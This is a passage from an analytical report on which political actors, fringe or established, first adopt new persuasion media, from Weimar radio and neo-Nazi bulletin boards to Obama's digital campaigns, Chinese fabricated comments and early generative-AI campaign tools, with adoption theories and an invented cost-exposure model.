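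The map starts in 2019, so it doesn't show who joined Facebook first. Health departments' early adoption is better documented. Rosemary Thackeray and colleagues reported in 2012 that 60% of American state health departments used at least one social media service, most commonly Twitter. Local departments, which deal with the public more directly, were much slower. Jenine Harris and colleagues reported in 2013 that 24% of them had a Facebook page and 8% a Twitter account. No comparable survey measures what share of anti-vaccine groups had pages in those years. These groups were plausibly ahead of the average county health department, since anyone can open a page in a few minutes without asking a supervisor. But the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that they were better connected by 2019.

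### The Islamic State on Twitter

The Islamic State was not an early adopter of Twitter. The White House joined in May 2009, years before the group became notorious there. The State Department began an English-language campaign against jihadist propaganda on the site in December 2013, but the group's supporters used Twitter on a far larger scale.

*The ISIS Twitter Census*, by J. M. Berger and Jonathon Morgan (Brookings Institution, 2015), estimated that ISIS supporters used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts between September and December 2014, although not all at the same time. The average account had about 1,000 followers. About three-quarters of the users had set their language to Arabic and nearly one in five to English.

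Berger and Morgan attributed much of the group's success to between 500 and 2,000 very active accounts, or about 1% to 4% of the accounts if the total was 46,000, which posted in concentrated bursts. A small, committed core could therefore make the movement look much bigger. A government press office would find this hard to copy openly. It could write as many messages as it liked, but it had no volunteers willing to repeat them all day and open new accounts whenever Twitter suspended the old ones.

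The census measured accounts and followers, so it can't show how many people the propaganda won over. Many of those followers were probably supporters already, and anyone who followed several of the accounts would be counted in each account's total.

### Who is missing from the record

These cases are all known because somebody found them alarming. Social workers also used bulletin boards in the 1980s, through a network called CUSSN that set up local boards for exchanging mail and files. An undated leaflet from the early years of computer messaging, *Building a Computer-Aided Appropriate Technology Community Network*, urged neighborhood and self-help groups to share technical and political news by computer. Histories of online persuasion rarely mention such people, probably because watchdog groups like the ADL had no reason to write reports about them.

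Organizations that monitor extremists have good reason to publicize what they find, and some extremists enjoy the publicity. Winter quotes a judgment that some early coverage of the neo-Nazi bulletin boards was "exaggerated". Matt Hale, who led the white supremacist World Church of the Creator, set up a web page for children and later admitted it was a stunt to get media attention.

Accounts of early adoption also tend to leave out failures. Folkscom, a social network for white nationalists, opened in 2005, attracted 2,000 members and closed the same year. Koehl's 1981 appeal for computers shows interest, but it isn't clear what came of it. For every adopter like Beam, there may have been several people like Noble who heard the pitch and said no, leaving little evidence for historians.

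A fairer test would list every fringe and mainstream group at one date and compare the shares that had adopted the tool. One such figure comes from a catalog of leading American far-right groups and individuals that the ADL published in 1996. Almost half of them were online by 1997, two years after Stormfront launched. That was a high rate for the time, but we would need the same figure for ordinary political groups of similar size to know whether the fringe was ahead.

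Stormfront is the strongest example of an early fringe site that lasted. According to Black, 2,000 people joined the day after Barack Obama's election in 2008, which suggests that being the best-known site of its kind helped when events sent people looking for one. But the next generation of the far right mostly gathered elsewhere. According to Winter, the alt-right spread through 4chan, Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, where it could reach people who would never have visited a site like Stormfront.

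## When did governments and established parties move first or catch up?

German radio is the best-measured case of a government using a new medium before its opponents. The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, kept the Nazis off the air for years, until Adolf Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations.

### German radio

In Germany, the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924. For about five years the stations stuck to concerts, lectures, sports and weather. In 1929 nationalists organized a referendum on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles, and the government responded by adding political news slanted in its own favor. It gave other parties airtime but refused it to the Nazis and the Communists. After Hitler took office on 30 January 1933, the same stations broadcast Nazi propaganda.

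Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these two changes to estimate how radio affected the Nazi vote. They compared how the vote changed between elections in places with stronger and weaker signals, rather than comparing places at a single election, because places with good reception probably differed in other ways too. They predicted signal strength from the position and power of the transmitters, and also used local subscription rates for 1931 to 1933. Where people could get radio, the Nazis gained less ground in 1930 and more in March 1933. Fixed differences between places can't easily explain why the effect reversed when the programs changed.

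The Nazis won 18.2% of the vote in September 1930. The team estimated that without radio the party would have won 22.3%, not far behind the Social Democrats' 24.5%. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, the party won 43.9%, and the team estimated that it would have won 41.0% without radio. The 2.9-point difference is about a quarter of the party's gain since the November 1932 election.

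The March election was only partly free. The Nazis had arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings. Comparing places removes the effect of terror that was equally bad everywhere, but some of the 2.9 points could still reflect terror if it was worse where reception was good.

The German government had political radio to itself for more than three years. This slowed the Nazis, but they still rose from 2.6% of the vote in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932 without any access to radio. When Hitler took office, he got the transmitters, the stations and an audience that had already bought radio sets. Whoever captures an institution can inherit its entire early lead, including everything the previous owner built to extend it.

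Listeners did not trust the Nazis so readily. Adena and colleagues also studied the effect of later antisemitic broadcasts, which they measured by deportations of Jews, most of which followed denunciations by ordinary Germans, and by open letters to a Nazi newspaper. Radio increased both in places with a long history of antisemitism but reduced them in places that had historically been tolerant.

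### Howard Dean and Barack Obama

Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont, ran for the 2004 Democratic presidential nomination without the backing of most party leaders. The political scientist David Karpf considers his campaign groundbreaking because it used Meetup.com to let volunteers start their own local groups. Dean also raised nearly $15 million in the third quarter of 2003, then a record for a Democrat, much of it from small online donations.

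Dean moved early but lost the nomination to John Kerry, and some of what he built helped his rivals. According to eWeek's *Trippis Two Americas*, his network was so open that the campaigns of Kerry, John Edwards and Wesley Clark could take names from its voter lists and pass them to their own volunteers, who wrote to those voters by hand.

The Democratic Party benefited more from Dean's campaign than he did. Kreiss (2016), in *Prototype Politics*, counts thirteen former staff members of the Dean and Clark efforts who later founded eighteen firms and organizations, many of which became prominent in Democratic politics. Barack Obama's 2008 campaign drew on this network and on the technology industry. Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes helped turn the campaign's website into an organizing tool, and Dan Siroker, who came from Google, devised many of its data analysis methods. The Washington Post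 reported after the election that Obama had raised more than $500 million online from about three million donors.

Obama's 2012 campaign was even larger, with a 54-person analytics team and a system called the Optimizer, which helped staff choose where to buy ads using data from cable television boxes. Kreiss and two graduate students identified 342 people who worked for the campaign in technology, digital media, data or analytics, compared with 87 for his Republican opponent, Mitt Romney.

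Obama was an established candidate by 2012 but had been closer to an outsider in the 2008 primaries. Kreiss's team found 54 technology staff on his primary campaign and nine on that of Hillary Clinton, whom many party leaders supported. Such counts are only a rough guide, though. The team also counted 34 for Kerry in 2004 and only six for President George W. Bush, yet campaign professionals widely agree that Bush had better voter data and a more advanced internet operation. The team relied partly on LinkedIn profiles, which probably miss more people from the earlier campaigns.

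Obama's use of Twitter shows that adopting a tool early can bring little benefit until many people use it. In the days after the 2008 election, users shared his victory tweet 157 times. In 2012, they shared a photograph of him embracing his wife more than 800,000 times in under three days.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many votes this technology won. The Republican Party concluded in its own review of 2012 that Obama's campaign had "contacted, persuaded and turned out their margin of victory". But a losing party has reason to blame its defeat on something it can buy before the next election. Good Authority's *The Democratic advantage in digital, data, and analytics isn't going away easily* (2015) claims more modestly that such tools help at the margins but don't win elections, for example by making voter contact more efficient and bringing in millions of dollars in extra small donations.

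### Does the party out of power innovate?

In *The MoveOn Effect*, Karpf proposed a theory of "Outparty Innovation Incentives" to explain why one American party adopts a political technology before the other. On this theory, the party that has lost power has more reason to experiment, because the winners already have a method that worked and a president can get attention without an innovative website.

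Conservatives used talk radio to great effect against Bill Clinton, but the Los Angeles Times article *With Click of a Mouse, Liberals Find Answer to Limbaugh* reported in 2003 that they found it harder to rally support for Bush that way, because talk radio is "a medium built on heat". Cone, in *A Different Kind of Culture War*, wrote before the 2008 election that conservatives had also led on the internet in the Clinton years. By the time he wrote, Democrats had taken the lead, and Obama had about twice as many Facebook friends as all the Republican candidates combined. Karpf described conservatives repeatedly failing to copy progressive online groups while Bush was president.

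MoveOn, the best-known of those groups, began in 1998, when Clinton was president but Republicans controlled Congress, so whether the Democrats were "out of power" depends on which branch of government matters. Hall, Heft and Vaughan (2025), in *Copycats?*, found that progressives in twenty other countries adopted MoveOn's model of organizing members by email to act quickly on many issues, and that some right-wing groups eventually did as well.

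Kreiss points out two cases that fit the theory badly. Bush was the sitting president in 2004 and had the better technology, and the Republicans fell further behind after they left the White House in 2009. The spring 2026 survey of political consultants' AI use also fits badly, since Republicans reported more daily use while their party held the presidency.

Kreiss proposes instead that parties change after they lose an election they believe they should have won, or come much closer to losing than they expected. Bush's narrow result in 2000 pushed Republicans to invest. Kerry's defeat did the same for Democrats, who then treated Dean's campaign as a model. After McCain lost in 2008, Republicans mostly concluded that no campaign could have overcome the state of the economy, so they changed little. They began to invest again after Romney's defeat in 2012, which they thought was avoidable.

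This account covers more of the cases, but it is harder to test. Researchers have to establish what party insiders believed about a defeat without inferring it from what they did afterward, or the explanation becomes circular. Both theories also rest on a handful of elections in one country.

A major party that is out of power is neither fringe nor dominant, so these cases don't settle whether fringe groups or the establishment move first. The Democrats in 2004 resembled a fringe group only in being temporarily out of power in Washington. They had wealthy donors, experienced staff, governors and the support of nearly half the voters. Even Dean, an outsider among presidential candidates, had governed Vermont for more than eleven years.

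Scholars also disagree about how long such a lead lasts. Kreiss quotes the political scientist Bruce Bimber, who expected rivals in presidential politics to match an innovation soon, as they had with radio, television and direct mail. The Democratic lead lasted through at least two presidential elections, longer than Bimber's view suggests. Kreiss attributes the lead's length to the people and firms that carried knowledge from one campaign to the next. From 2004 to 2014, technology staff from Democratic presidential campaigns founded 67 firms and organizations, and Republican staff founded 15.

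Such a lead also has to be maintained. *Rethinking Political Innovation*, by Karpf, describes the New Organizing Institute, which trained Democratic and progressive digital campaigners from 2005 until it fell apart in 2015. Poor management played a part, but Karpf also thinks donors lost interest once the institute was no longer new. He now believes that people in politics overrate innovation and neglect maintenance. He adds that an advantage disappears when other groups copy it. In his example, a legislator who usually gets 20 phone calls about an issue will notice 100. Other groups then start making 100 calls too, and soon everybody needs 100 calls to get the attention that 20 used to get.

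### Governments that post as ordinary people

China's government may have been among the first to routinely post fake public comments. Accounts of the practice usually start in 2004, when Changsha's propaganda department reportedly hired people to post online, though the evidence for that date is thin. Critics called the writers the "50 cent party", after the sum they supposedly got for each post.

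In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year. They extrapolated this national total from one district propaganda office's leaked emails from 2013 and 2014, so it is much less certain than their findings about the leaked posts themselves.

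People had long suspected that as many as two million writers were involved. If both figures are right, the average writer produced about 224 posts a year, or fewer than one per working day. That workload is more like an occasional duty for office workers than a full-time job. Most governments would struggle to find two million people for it.

King and colleagues found that these writers avoided arguing with the government's critics, contrary to what most observers had assumed. The writers mostly posted praise of China and the Communist Party, often in bursts, which changed the subject. The study describes what the government posted and what it was probably trying to do, but doesn't measure how many readers were distracted or persuaded.

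Researchers at Oxford counted the countries where at least one government agency or political party used social media to manipulate public opinion. *The Global Disinformation Order* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2019) gives totals of 28 countries in 2017, 48 in 2018 and 70 in 2019. *Social media manipulation by political actors an industrial scale problem* (University of Oxford, 2021) puts the 2020 total at 81.

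The practice almost certainly spread, but probably more slowly than these numbers rose. Operations can run for years before a journalist or platform exposes them, and many more people were looking for them after 2016. The inventories also can't show whether governments adopted the practice before fringe groups, because the researchers set out to find governments and parties.

Some of these governments and parties hired outside help. Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021), in *Industrialized Disinformation*, found 48 instances in one year of private companies running manipulation campaigns for a political actor. They traced almost $60 million in spending on such firms since 2009. Over about eleven years, that averages a little over $5 million a year worldwide, so either the work is very cheap or, more likely, most of the contracts remain secret. A small party with enough money could hire the same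 firms instead of building its own propaganda department.

### Does the internet help small parties?

Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether the internet makes competition between parties more equal. The equalization view is that it helps small parties because a website costs far less than television advertising and no editor can refuse to carry it. Cornfield and Rainie recall the early hope that campaigns would become cheaper and that lobbyists, consultants and other middlemen would lose influence. The normalization view is that large parties soon dominate online too, because they can pay for better sites and full-time staff and more people look for them.

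Comparative studies mostly support normalization. Michael Margolis, David Resnick and Joel Wolfe compared party websites in the United States and Britain in 1999 and concluded that the major parties dominated in both countries. Small parties could get online easily, but they remained minor there. The National Front's website, for example, had eight pages that year.

In a 2016 study of France, Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, Karolina Koc-Michalska, Darren Lilleker and colleagues found that the parties with the most resources tended to run the most capable online campaigns, even though social media gave every party the same free tools. They found little innovation overall. Parties that made the most use of interactive features also did better in the vote, but this is only a correlation, and those parties may well have been better at the rest of campaigning too.

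The same pattern appears among activist groups. Washington Monthly's *Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders* describes the sociologist Jen Schradie's research in North Carolina, which found that digital activism strengthened groups that were already relatively well off. Conservative Tea Party activists kept up better than left-wing groups, which struggled to organize well enough for online work.

The best counterexample is Italy's Five Star Movement. The comedian Beppe Grillo started a blog in 2005, and his supporters organized through Meetup, as Dean's had. The movement became a party in 2009 and won about a quarter of the vote in the 2013 general election. Few small parties could repeat this, because Grillo was already famous before he started the blog.

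Fundraising may be more equal than campaigning. In a 2013 review of research on American campaigns, Karpf reported that researchers generally agreed small donations had grown and tended to go to polarizing candidates. A candidate whom party donors dislike can now raise money without them. Karpf also found that the internet had not changed the basic inequalities in who takes part in politics.

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Nearly every party soon has a website or a Facebook page, so the internet looks equalizing in studies that only check whether a party has one. Studies that measure the quality of the page or the size of its audience still find a gap between large and small parties. Most of the small parties in these studies are greens, liberals or regionalists, which are fringe only in size.

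### Do outsiders try and large organizations scale?

A compromise between the two rules would be that outsiders try a tool first and large organizations are the first to use it at scale. The table compares this with the better-documented cases, including three from the early history of computer networks.

| Medium | First known political users | First users at scale | Time between | Measured effect |
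|---|---|---|---|---|
| German radio | Weimar government, 1929 | Weimar government, by 1930 | About a year at most | Nazi vote 4.1 points lower in 1930; 2.9 points higher in March 1933, under Nazi control |
| Dial-up bulletin boards | American neo-Nazis, 1984, possibly | No clear case | Not applicable | None |
| US political websites | Dianne Feinstein and the White House, 1994 | White House, 1995 | About a year | Requests for pages only |
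| US online fundraising | Dean and other insurgents, by 2003 | Obama, 2008 | About five years | More than $500 million raised; effect on votes unknown |
| US voter data | No agreed first user | Bush, 2004 | Unknown | No separate estimate |
| Fake comments in China | Local propaganda offices, about 2004 | Chinese government, by 2013 | Nine years at most | About 448 million posts a year; effect on opinion unknown |

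The compromise, that fringe actors try a tool first and mainstream actors then scale it, fits only online fundraising well, and even there the campaign that reached scale had started as an insurgent campaign. The bulletin boards fit the first half, since fringe actors tried them first. Governments both tried and scaled German radio, the White House website and the Chinese comments.

The second half of the rule holds up better than the first. In five of the six cases, a government or a major presidential campaign was the first to operate at a large scale. But these are famous cases, not a representative sample, and the table omits two important exceptions, the Islamic State on Twitter and anti-vaccine groups on Facebook. In both, volunteers did work that a large organization would have had to pay for.

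The compromise also doesn't account for the Nazis' use of radio. They were outsiders who neither tried it first nor built it up, and they gained control of the whole broadcasting system by taking office.

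## What determines which groups adopt a new persuasion tool first?

American neo-Nazis were among the first to use bulletin boards for politics, while in Germany the government was the first to use radio for politics. The order of adoption probably depends on how risky and expensive a tool is and on who is considering it.

### Becker's health officers

The public health researcher Marshall Becker reported in 1970 that well-connected American health officers were the first to adopt a program that seemed safe and uncontroversial, while marginal officers were the first to adopt one that seemed risky. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) summarizes Becker's explanation that well-connected officers were more anxious to protect their professional reputations.

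Becker's earlier article, *Predictors of Innovative Behavior Among Local Health Officers* (1969), appears to use the same survey. It covers 95 of the 103 health officers in three states. Five experienced officers rated 18 programs by how easily health departments would accept them. Becker used these ratings to choose an easy program, measles immunization, and a hard one, diabetes screening, then found out when each officer had adopted them.

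Officers who looked to their profession more than to their local community tended to adopt both programs early. The correlation was 0.46 for measles immunization and 0.36 for diabetes screening, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation for diabetes screening was lower because the "pioneers", the first two officers in each state to start screening, scored low on this measure. Without them, the two correlations were about the same.

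Six pioneers, two in each of three states, are very few to build a theory on. All six gave their communities the top rating for willingness to innovate, so they may have been less daring than they look. A program that seemed risky to the profession could have been quite safe in their own communities.

If Becker's finding carries over to AI persuasion, established parties should be the first to test ads on simulated voters, a practice the public never sees, and fringe groups should be the first to run networks of fake accounts. The pioneers' ratings suggest that a group's own audience matters too. An anti-vaccine site might lose nothing if a newspaper exposed its bots, because its readers already distrust newspapers. But the finding may not carry over, because Becker studied individual officials choosing among respectable programs, and even the most marginal officials worked for a government.

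### Rogers on deviants

Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book reviewed 506 studies of how innovations spread, wrote that the earliest innovators break so many norms that others see them as "highly deviant". Rogers thought this limited their influence. Most people wait until someone they respect has adopted a new idea, and the second wave of adopters is better integrated into the community than the first.

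Deviant innovators can be well off. Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross studied 259 Iowa farmers in the 1940s and found that the first to plant hybrid corn had larger farms, higher incomes and more schooling than those who followed. These early adopters could afford the loss if a field failed. Mike Adams of Natural News fits this description fairly well, since he was an outcast from medicine who had run a software company.

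Becker and Rogers agree about risky tools but disagree about safe ones. Becker expected well-connected people to adopt safe tools first. Granovetter cites a study that supports him, in which doctors whose colleagues named them most often took up a new drug substantially earlier.

Granovetter questioned how an innovation could spread from pioneers who really are marginal. He suggested that risky innovations spread through people with many weak ties, meaning acquaintances in different social circles. In politics, these people could be consultants and former campaign staff. Howard Dean's former staff, for example, founded firms that served later Democratic campaigns. A propagandist who works in secret has few such ties, so rivals may learn about a covert technique only when a journalist exposes it.

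### Horowitz on money and organization

The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed adoption capacity theory to explain which armies adopt new ways of fighting. The theory is based on how much money and other resources an innovation requires (financial intensity) and how well a group can change its doctrine, training and routines (organizational capital). Rich organizations have the advantage when an innovation is expensive but fits the way they already work. If it is cheap but disruptive, young groups are better placed to adopt it because fewer of their members have built careers on the old methods.

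In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, Horowitz (2010) tested the theory on terrorist groups' adoption of suicide bombing. Almost any group could afford the equipment for an attack, which cost about $150, but groups had to change how they recruited and trained. Established groups such as the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Provisional IRA took years to adopt the tactic or never did. Very young religious groups were likely to adopt it, and the probability fell sharply with a religious group's age. Groups also learned from each other. Al Qaeda had money and committed members but still sent people to learn from Hezbollah, despite deep religious differences.

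Gilli and Gilli reexamined the same case in *The spread of military innovations* and concluded that it doesn't support Horowitz's theory once the problems in his research design are addressed. They argue that groups adopt a new method partly for tactical reasons, to overcome an enemy with better technology.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) applied the theory to military AI. He expected that if commercial companies drove AI's development, it would spread quickly and give early users little lasting advantage, since many countries could obtain similar systems. He also warned that leading militaries often struggle with disruptive change, because people who believe their organization is already ahead are hard to persuade that it should change. For example, the British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but first saw it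 as a way to carry spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies transformed naval warfare by using it as a mobile airfield.

The theory predicts different early adopters for different persuasion tools. Drafting emails with a chatbot is cheap and changes little about how a group works, so almost any group can do it. Letting a chatbot talk to voters is also fairly cheap, but the campaign gives up control over its exact words, which should bother an old party more than a new one. Training a persuasion model on millions of paid conversations would favor the groups with the most money.

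The theories differ most clearly about tools that are cheap, disruptive and risky to a group's reputation, such as a network of AI-run fake accounts:

| Group | Becker and Rogers | Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| New fringe group | Early | Early |
| Old fringe group with settled methods | Early | Late |
| New campaign that wants to be respectable | Late | Early |
| State that already runs fake accounts | Unclear | Early, because AI only speeds up existing work |

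Some historical evidence supports the second row. Aryan Nations kept relying mainly on print even after Louis Beam opened a bulletin board in its name, as Horowitz's theory would predict for an organization with settled habits. Beam fits Rogers's theory better.

### Cost and skill

The cost of AI persuasion depends heavily on the tool. A general-purpose assistant can write posts for free or for a small subscription. For a chatbot that argues with voters, The Star's opinion column *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* estimated about $50,000 in computing costs and a few weeks of work, or less with an open-source model. A national party could easily afford that, but it is about fifteen times the price of a starter computer system in 1983, in 2024 dollars. Someone in Beam's position today might be able to afford AI-written posts years before such a chatbot.

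Extremists who ran bulletin boards in the 1980s needed more technical skill than groups using language models need now. A language model takes instructions in ordinary English and can also help write the software. This should help small groups more than large ones, which could already hire programmers.

Besides paying for a chatbot, a large organization needs lawyers to read the contract, someone to check the chatbot's answers, and permission for staff to use it. The Democratic National Committee's ban on ChatGPT and Claude had nothing to do with the price of a subscription. Horowitz's distinction is useful here because a tool can be nearly free to buy and still be hard for an institution to adopt.

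### Exclusion from established media

A group that newspapers and broadcasters ignore has more to gain from a new medium than one they quote every day, which is why Nick Griffin wanted the British National Party online. Gilli and Gilli have a similar idea, that groups adopt a method when their opponents have a better one. Karpf theorizes that parties that have lost power have a similar incentive, though they still get plenty of press.

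However, AI does less than the web did to help excluded groups reach people. A website let the British National Party publish to anyone who looked for it, whereas a language model produces messages but doesn't supply readers. The Star's column makes this point about persuasive chatbots. The experiments that found large effects paid people to take part. A campaign can't alter ChatGPT, which about 900 million people used each week at the time, so it has to put its own bot on a website or text voters and hope they reply.

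Exclusion should therefore lead groups toward AI tools that distribute messages as well as produce them. Groups can do this with automated accounts, or by publishing large numbers of articles online in the hope that general-purpose assistants will repeat them. A fringe group that already has a large following gains less from either method, but more from cheap text and video, because it has somewhere to post them.

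### Reputation and the law

Becker's explanation for why central figures avoid risky innovations holds only if exposure harms them, or if people at least believe it does. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) used three studies, run between April and June 2024, to test whether American voters punish parties that use AI to deceive.

In the first, 1,199 people judged campaign uses of AI. About 76% were worried by fake grassroots activity on social media, and 70% thought it violated campaign norms. The figures for using AI to allocate a campaign's resources were 50% and 48%. People also disliked some uses that needn't involve deception. Automated interactions, which include chatbots for volunteers and supporters, worried 68%, almost as many as deceptive robocalls. A campaign that openly uses a chatbot may therefore be taking a bigger risk than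 it expects.

The second study randomly divided 1,985 people into four groups. Three groups each read about a different way campaigns use AI (deception, voter outreach or internal operations), and the fourth read nothing. Reading about deception made people more worried but didn't significantly change how they felt about the parties. It also raised support for a complete stop to AI development and use, from 29% among those who read nothing to 38%.

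The third study tested the penalty directly, with 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by a Democratic candidate, some about the same by a Republican, and the rest read nothing. Partisans who read about their own side's deception were more likely to see a violation of norms, but they didn't like their party any less. Independents didn't rate either party lower. Further tests ruled out substantial changes in any of the three groups.

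If these results hold in real campaigns, a party that deceives voters keeps whatever it gains, while the public demands restrictions that also affect AI companies and honest users. A campaign manager might therefore conclude that deception is less risky than it seems.

But the experiments used short written descriptions and measured feelings about parties. A scandal that names a candidate and runs for weeks could do more damage, particularly in a primary, where voters can reject a candidate without abandoning their party. The result is also hard to extend to health agencies. Few people are loyal to the World Health Organization the way they are to a party, and an agency caught running fake accounts would damage the trust its advice depends on.

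Legal risk also falls mostly on people the authorities can find. In January 2024, New Hampshire's attorney general began investigating robocalls in which a voice that sounded like an AI-generated Joe Biden urged people not to vote in the state's primary. According to Spectrum News' *OpenAI suspends company over Dean Phillips voice bot* (2024), the caller ID appeared to have been faked to show the treasurer of a committee promoting a write-in campaign for Biden. An anonymous caller can shift some of the harm to an innocent opponent, at least until investigators trace the call.

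### Access to models

That same month, OpenAI cut off the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Minnesota congressman challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. It was the first known case of OpenAI restricting the use of AI in a political campaign. Phillips was a long shot, but his supporters had money and connections. The bot's sponsor was a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. One of its two founders had been chief of staff to OpenAI's Sam Altman, and the investor Bill Ackman gave it $1 million, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI suspends bot developer for Democrat presidential candidate Dean Phillips*.

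The super PAC hired a start-up called Delphi to build the bot, which spoke with visitors in an imitation of Phillips's voice. The site carried a notice that the bot was an AI and might say things that were wrong. When The Washington Post asked about OpenAI's ban on political campaigning, Matt Krisiloff, one of the super PAC's founders, said he had asked Delphi to replace ChatGPT with open-source technology. OpenAI suspended Delphi's account anyway, and Delphi took the bot down. Spectrum News reported that Delphi apologized and banned all political organizations and individuals from its platform.

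OpenAI has kept its ban since then but revised the wording. Its *Usage Policies* (2025) lists updates in January 2024, January 2025 and October 2025. The last update put all the company's products under one set of rules, which prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (discouraging people from voting). OpenAI also excluded political content when it introduced advertising in ChatGPT, according to its *Ad policies*.

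OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines the banned activity as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if the message only implies support. Some campaign work is allowed, and the word "scaled" suggests that a party could break the rule by generating thousands of ads, while an aide asking for help with a single speech would not. A chatbot like the one Defend Our Courts used in Wisconsin seems to fall within the definition, so a group that wanted one would need another company's model.

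On 20 October, two weeks before the midterms, OpenAI updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) to describe neutral help for voters. ChatGPT could now give them registration deadlines and polling places from Democracy Works, which compiles the information with election officials. OpenAI was willing to have its assistant talk to millions of voters about the election while it barred campaigns from using the same models to persuade them in bulk.

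Such a ban affects an honest campaign more than a covert one. An honest campaign's violations are easy to find because it buys access under its own name or through a contractor, discloses the bot, and answers reporters' questions. Its contractor may also have other customers to consider, as Delphi did. A covert user can open accounts under false names, ask for one harmless-looking task at a time, and start again after a suspension.

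An AI service's refusal can have limited effect on a covert operation. In a case from February 2026, ChatGPT declined to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Those operations evidently had people and tools besides ChatGPT. Still, using a commercial service can expose a covert operation. OpenAI learned about this one from the user's requests, which it could not have seen if the user had run an open-weight model privately.

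Law-abiding groups can also use open-weight models, as Krisiloff's request shows, so bans by commercial providers probably delay honest campaigns more than they stop them.

### An invented example

A simple rule brings these causes together. A group adopts a tool when its expected gain is greater than the cost plus the probability of exposure multiplied by the damage that exposure would do:

Gain > cost + (probability of exposure × damage)

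Suppose that a fringe group and an established party are both considering a network of fake accounts. The numbers are invented. The fringe group would gain 20 and has no reputation to lose, so exposure would do it no damage. The party would gain 200, but it has a 0.3 chance of exposure, which would do 1,000 in damage, so its expected loss is 300. The network costs either of them 30 at first, and the cost halves each year.

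| Year | Cost | Fringe group's net gain | Party's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | −10 | −130 |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | −115 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 12.5 | −107.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 16.25 | −103.75 |

The fringe group adopts after one year. The party stands to gain ten times as much but never adopts, even if the network becomes free, because its expected loss of 300 exceeds its gain of 200. It will adopt only if its chance of exposure falls or people come to mind fake accounts less. Suppose that by year 3 people mind them less, and the damage from exposure halves to 500. The expected loss is then 150, and the party comes out 46.25 ahead.

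A different tool can reverse the order. Suppose an openly labeled chatbot is certain to be noticed, so the probability is 1, but the damage is only 100. With the other numbers unchanged, the party's total cost in year 0 is 130, below its gain of 200, so it adopts at once, a year before the fringe group can afford to. If the chatbot cost 90 at first, the party would still adopt immediately, but the fringe group would wait three years for the cost to fall below 20.

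The party could also be the first to use the fake accounts. If voters impose no penalty, as Jungherr and colleagues' experiments might suggest, and the party has no other damage to fear, it gains 170 by adopting in year 0. Its decision depends on the damage it expects, so a party that overestimates voters' anger will hold back for no good reason.

The cost is the only one of these quantities that anyone can estimate with much confidence. Nobody has a good figure for the gain in votes, and *Don't Panic Yet* argues that people overestimated generative AI's influence on the 2024 elections. The probability of exposure is unknown because researchers can count only the operations that were caught. An estimate of the damage from exposure would have to include lost votes, lost donors, prosecutions and suspended accounts. Exposure might even help fringe groups that want publicity.

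The rule also leaves out how groups respond to each other. A party may adopt a tool it dislikes because it expects its opponent to use it, or it may wait for its opponent to make the first embarrassing mistake. Jungherr and colleagues recommend interviewing campaign staff and consultants to find out how rich and poor campaigns weigh these risks, and whether populists and other challengers are more willing to deceive.

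## Which parties and candidates have used generative AI most?

Republicans have been the heaviest known users of generative AI in American campaigns, and they controlled the White House and Congress when they ran most of their AI ads. In Europe, far-right parties stand out for their use of it, including some that were in government. The earliest users were more mixed.

### The first synthetic politicians

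In May 2018 the Flemish socialist party sp.a posted a video in which Donald Trump appeared to urge Belgians to leave the Paris climate agreement. The party wanted people to sign a petition for stronger climate policy. At the end the fake Trump said that the video was fake, but the Dutch subtitles left that line out, and some viewers thought the speech was real. The lip movements were crude, and it is unclear how much machine learning went into them.

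Just before Delhi's election in February 2020, India's governing party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), circulated altered clips of Manoj Tiwari, its leader in the city. They showed him attacking the local government in English and in Haryanvi, a language of northern India. Tiwari had recorded the message in Hindi, and software matched his lips to a new soundtrack. A party official told Vice that the clips went to 5,800 WhatsApp groups and reached about 15 million people. WhatsApp limited groups to 256 members at the time, so the groups could have held at most 1.5 million people, and anyone else would have had to see the clips through forwarding. The BJP won 8 of the 70 seats.

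Yoon Suk-yeol, the main opposition candidate in South Korea's 2022 presidential election, had an avatar called AI Yoon that answered voters' questions with lines written by his staff. He won by less than a percentage point. In the United States, the Republican National Committee answered Joe Biden's re-election announcement in April 2023 with an ad made of AI-generated images of an imagined second term.

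Long-shot candidates came to the technology a little later and mostly used it to talk with voters. In 2023 Francis Suarez, the mayor of Miami, and Asa Hutchinson, a former governor of Arkansas, put chatbots on the websites of their presidential campaigns. That December Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, began using Ashley, an AI caller that told voters it was an AI and discussed her policies. She lost the primary. Jason Palmer, a little-known businessman who also offered voters a chatbot version of himself, beat Biden 51 votes to 40 in American Samoa's Democratic caucus in March 2024. With so few votes cast, a few energetic local helpers could have decided the result.

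| Early user | Few resources | Far from power | Rejects expert consensus | Methods others call illegitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sp.a, 2018 | No | In opposition | No | Some viewers felt deceived |
| BJP in Delhi, 2020 | No | Only in Delhi | Not in these clips | Disputed, since the clips carried no label |
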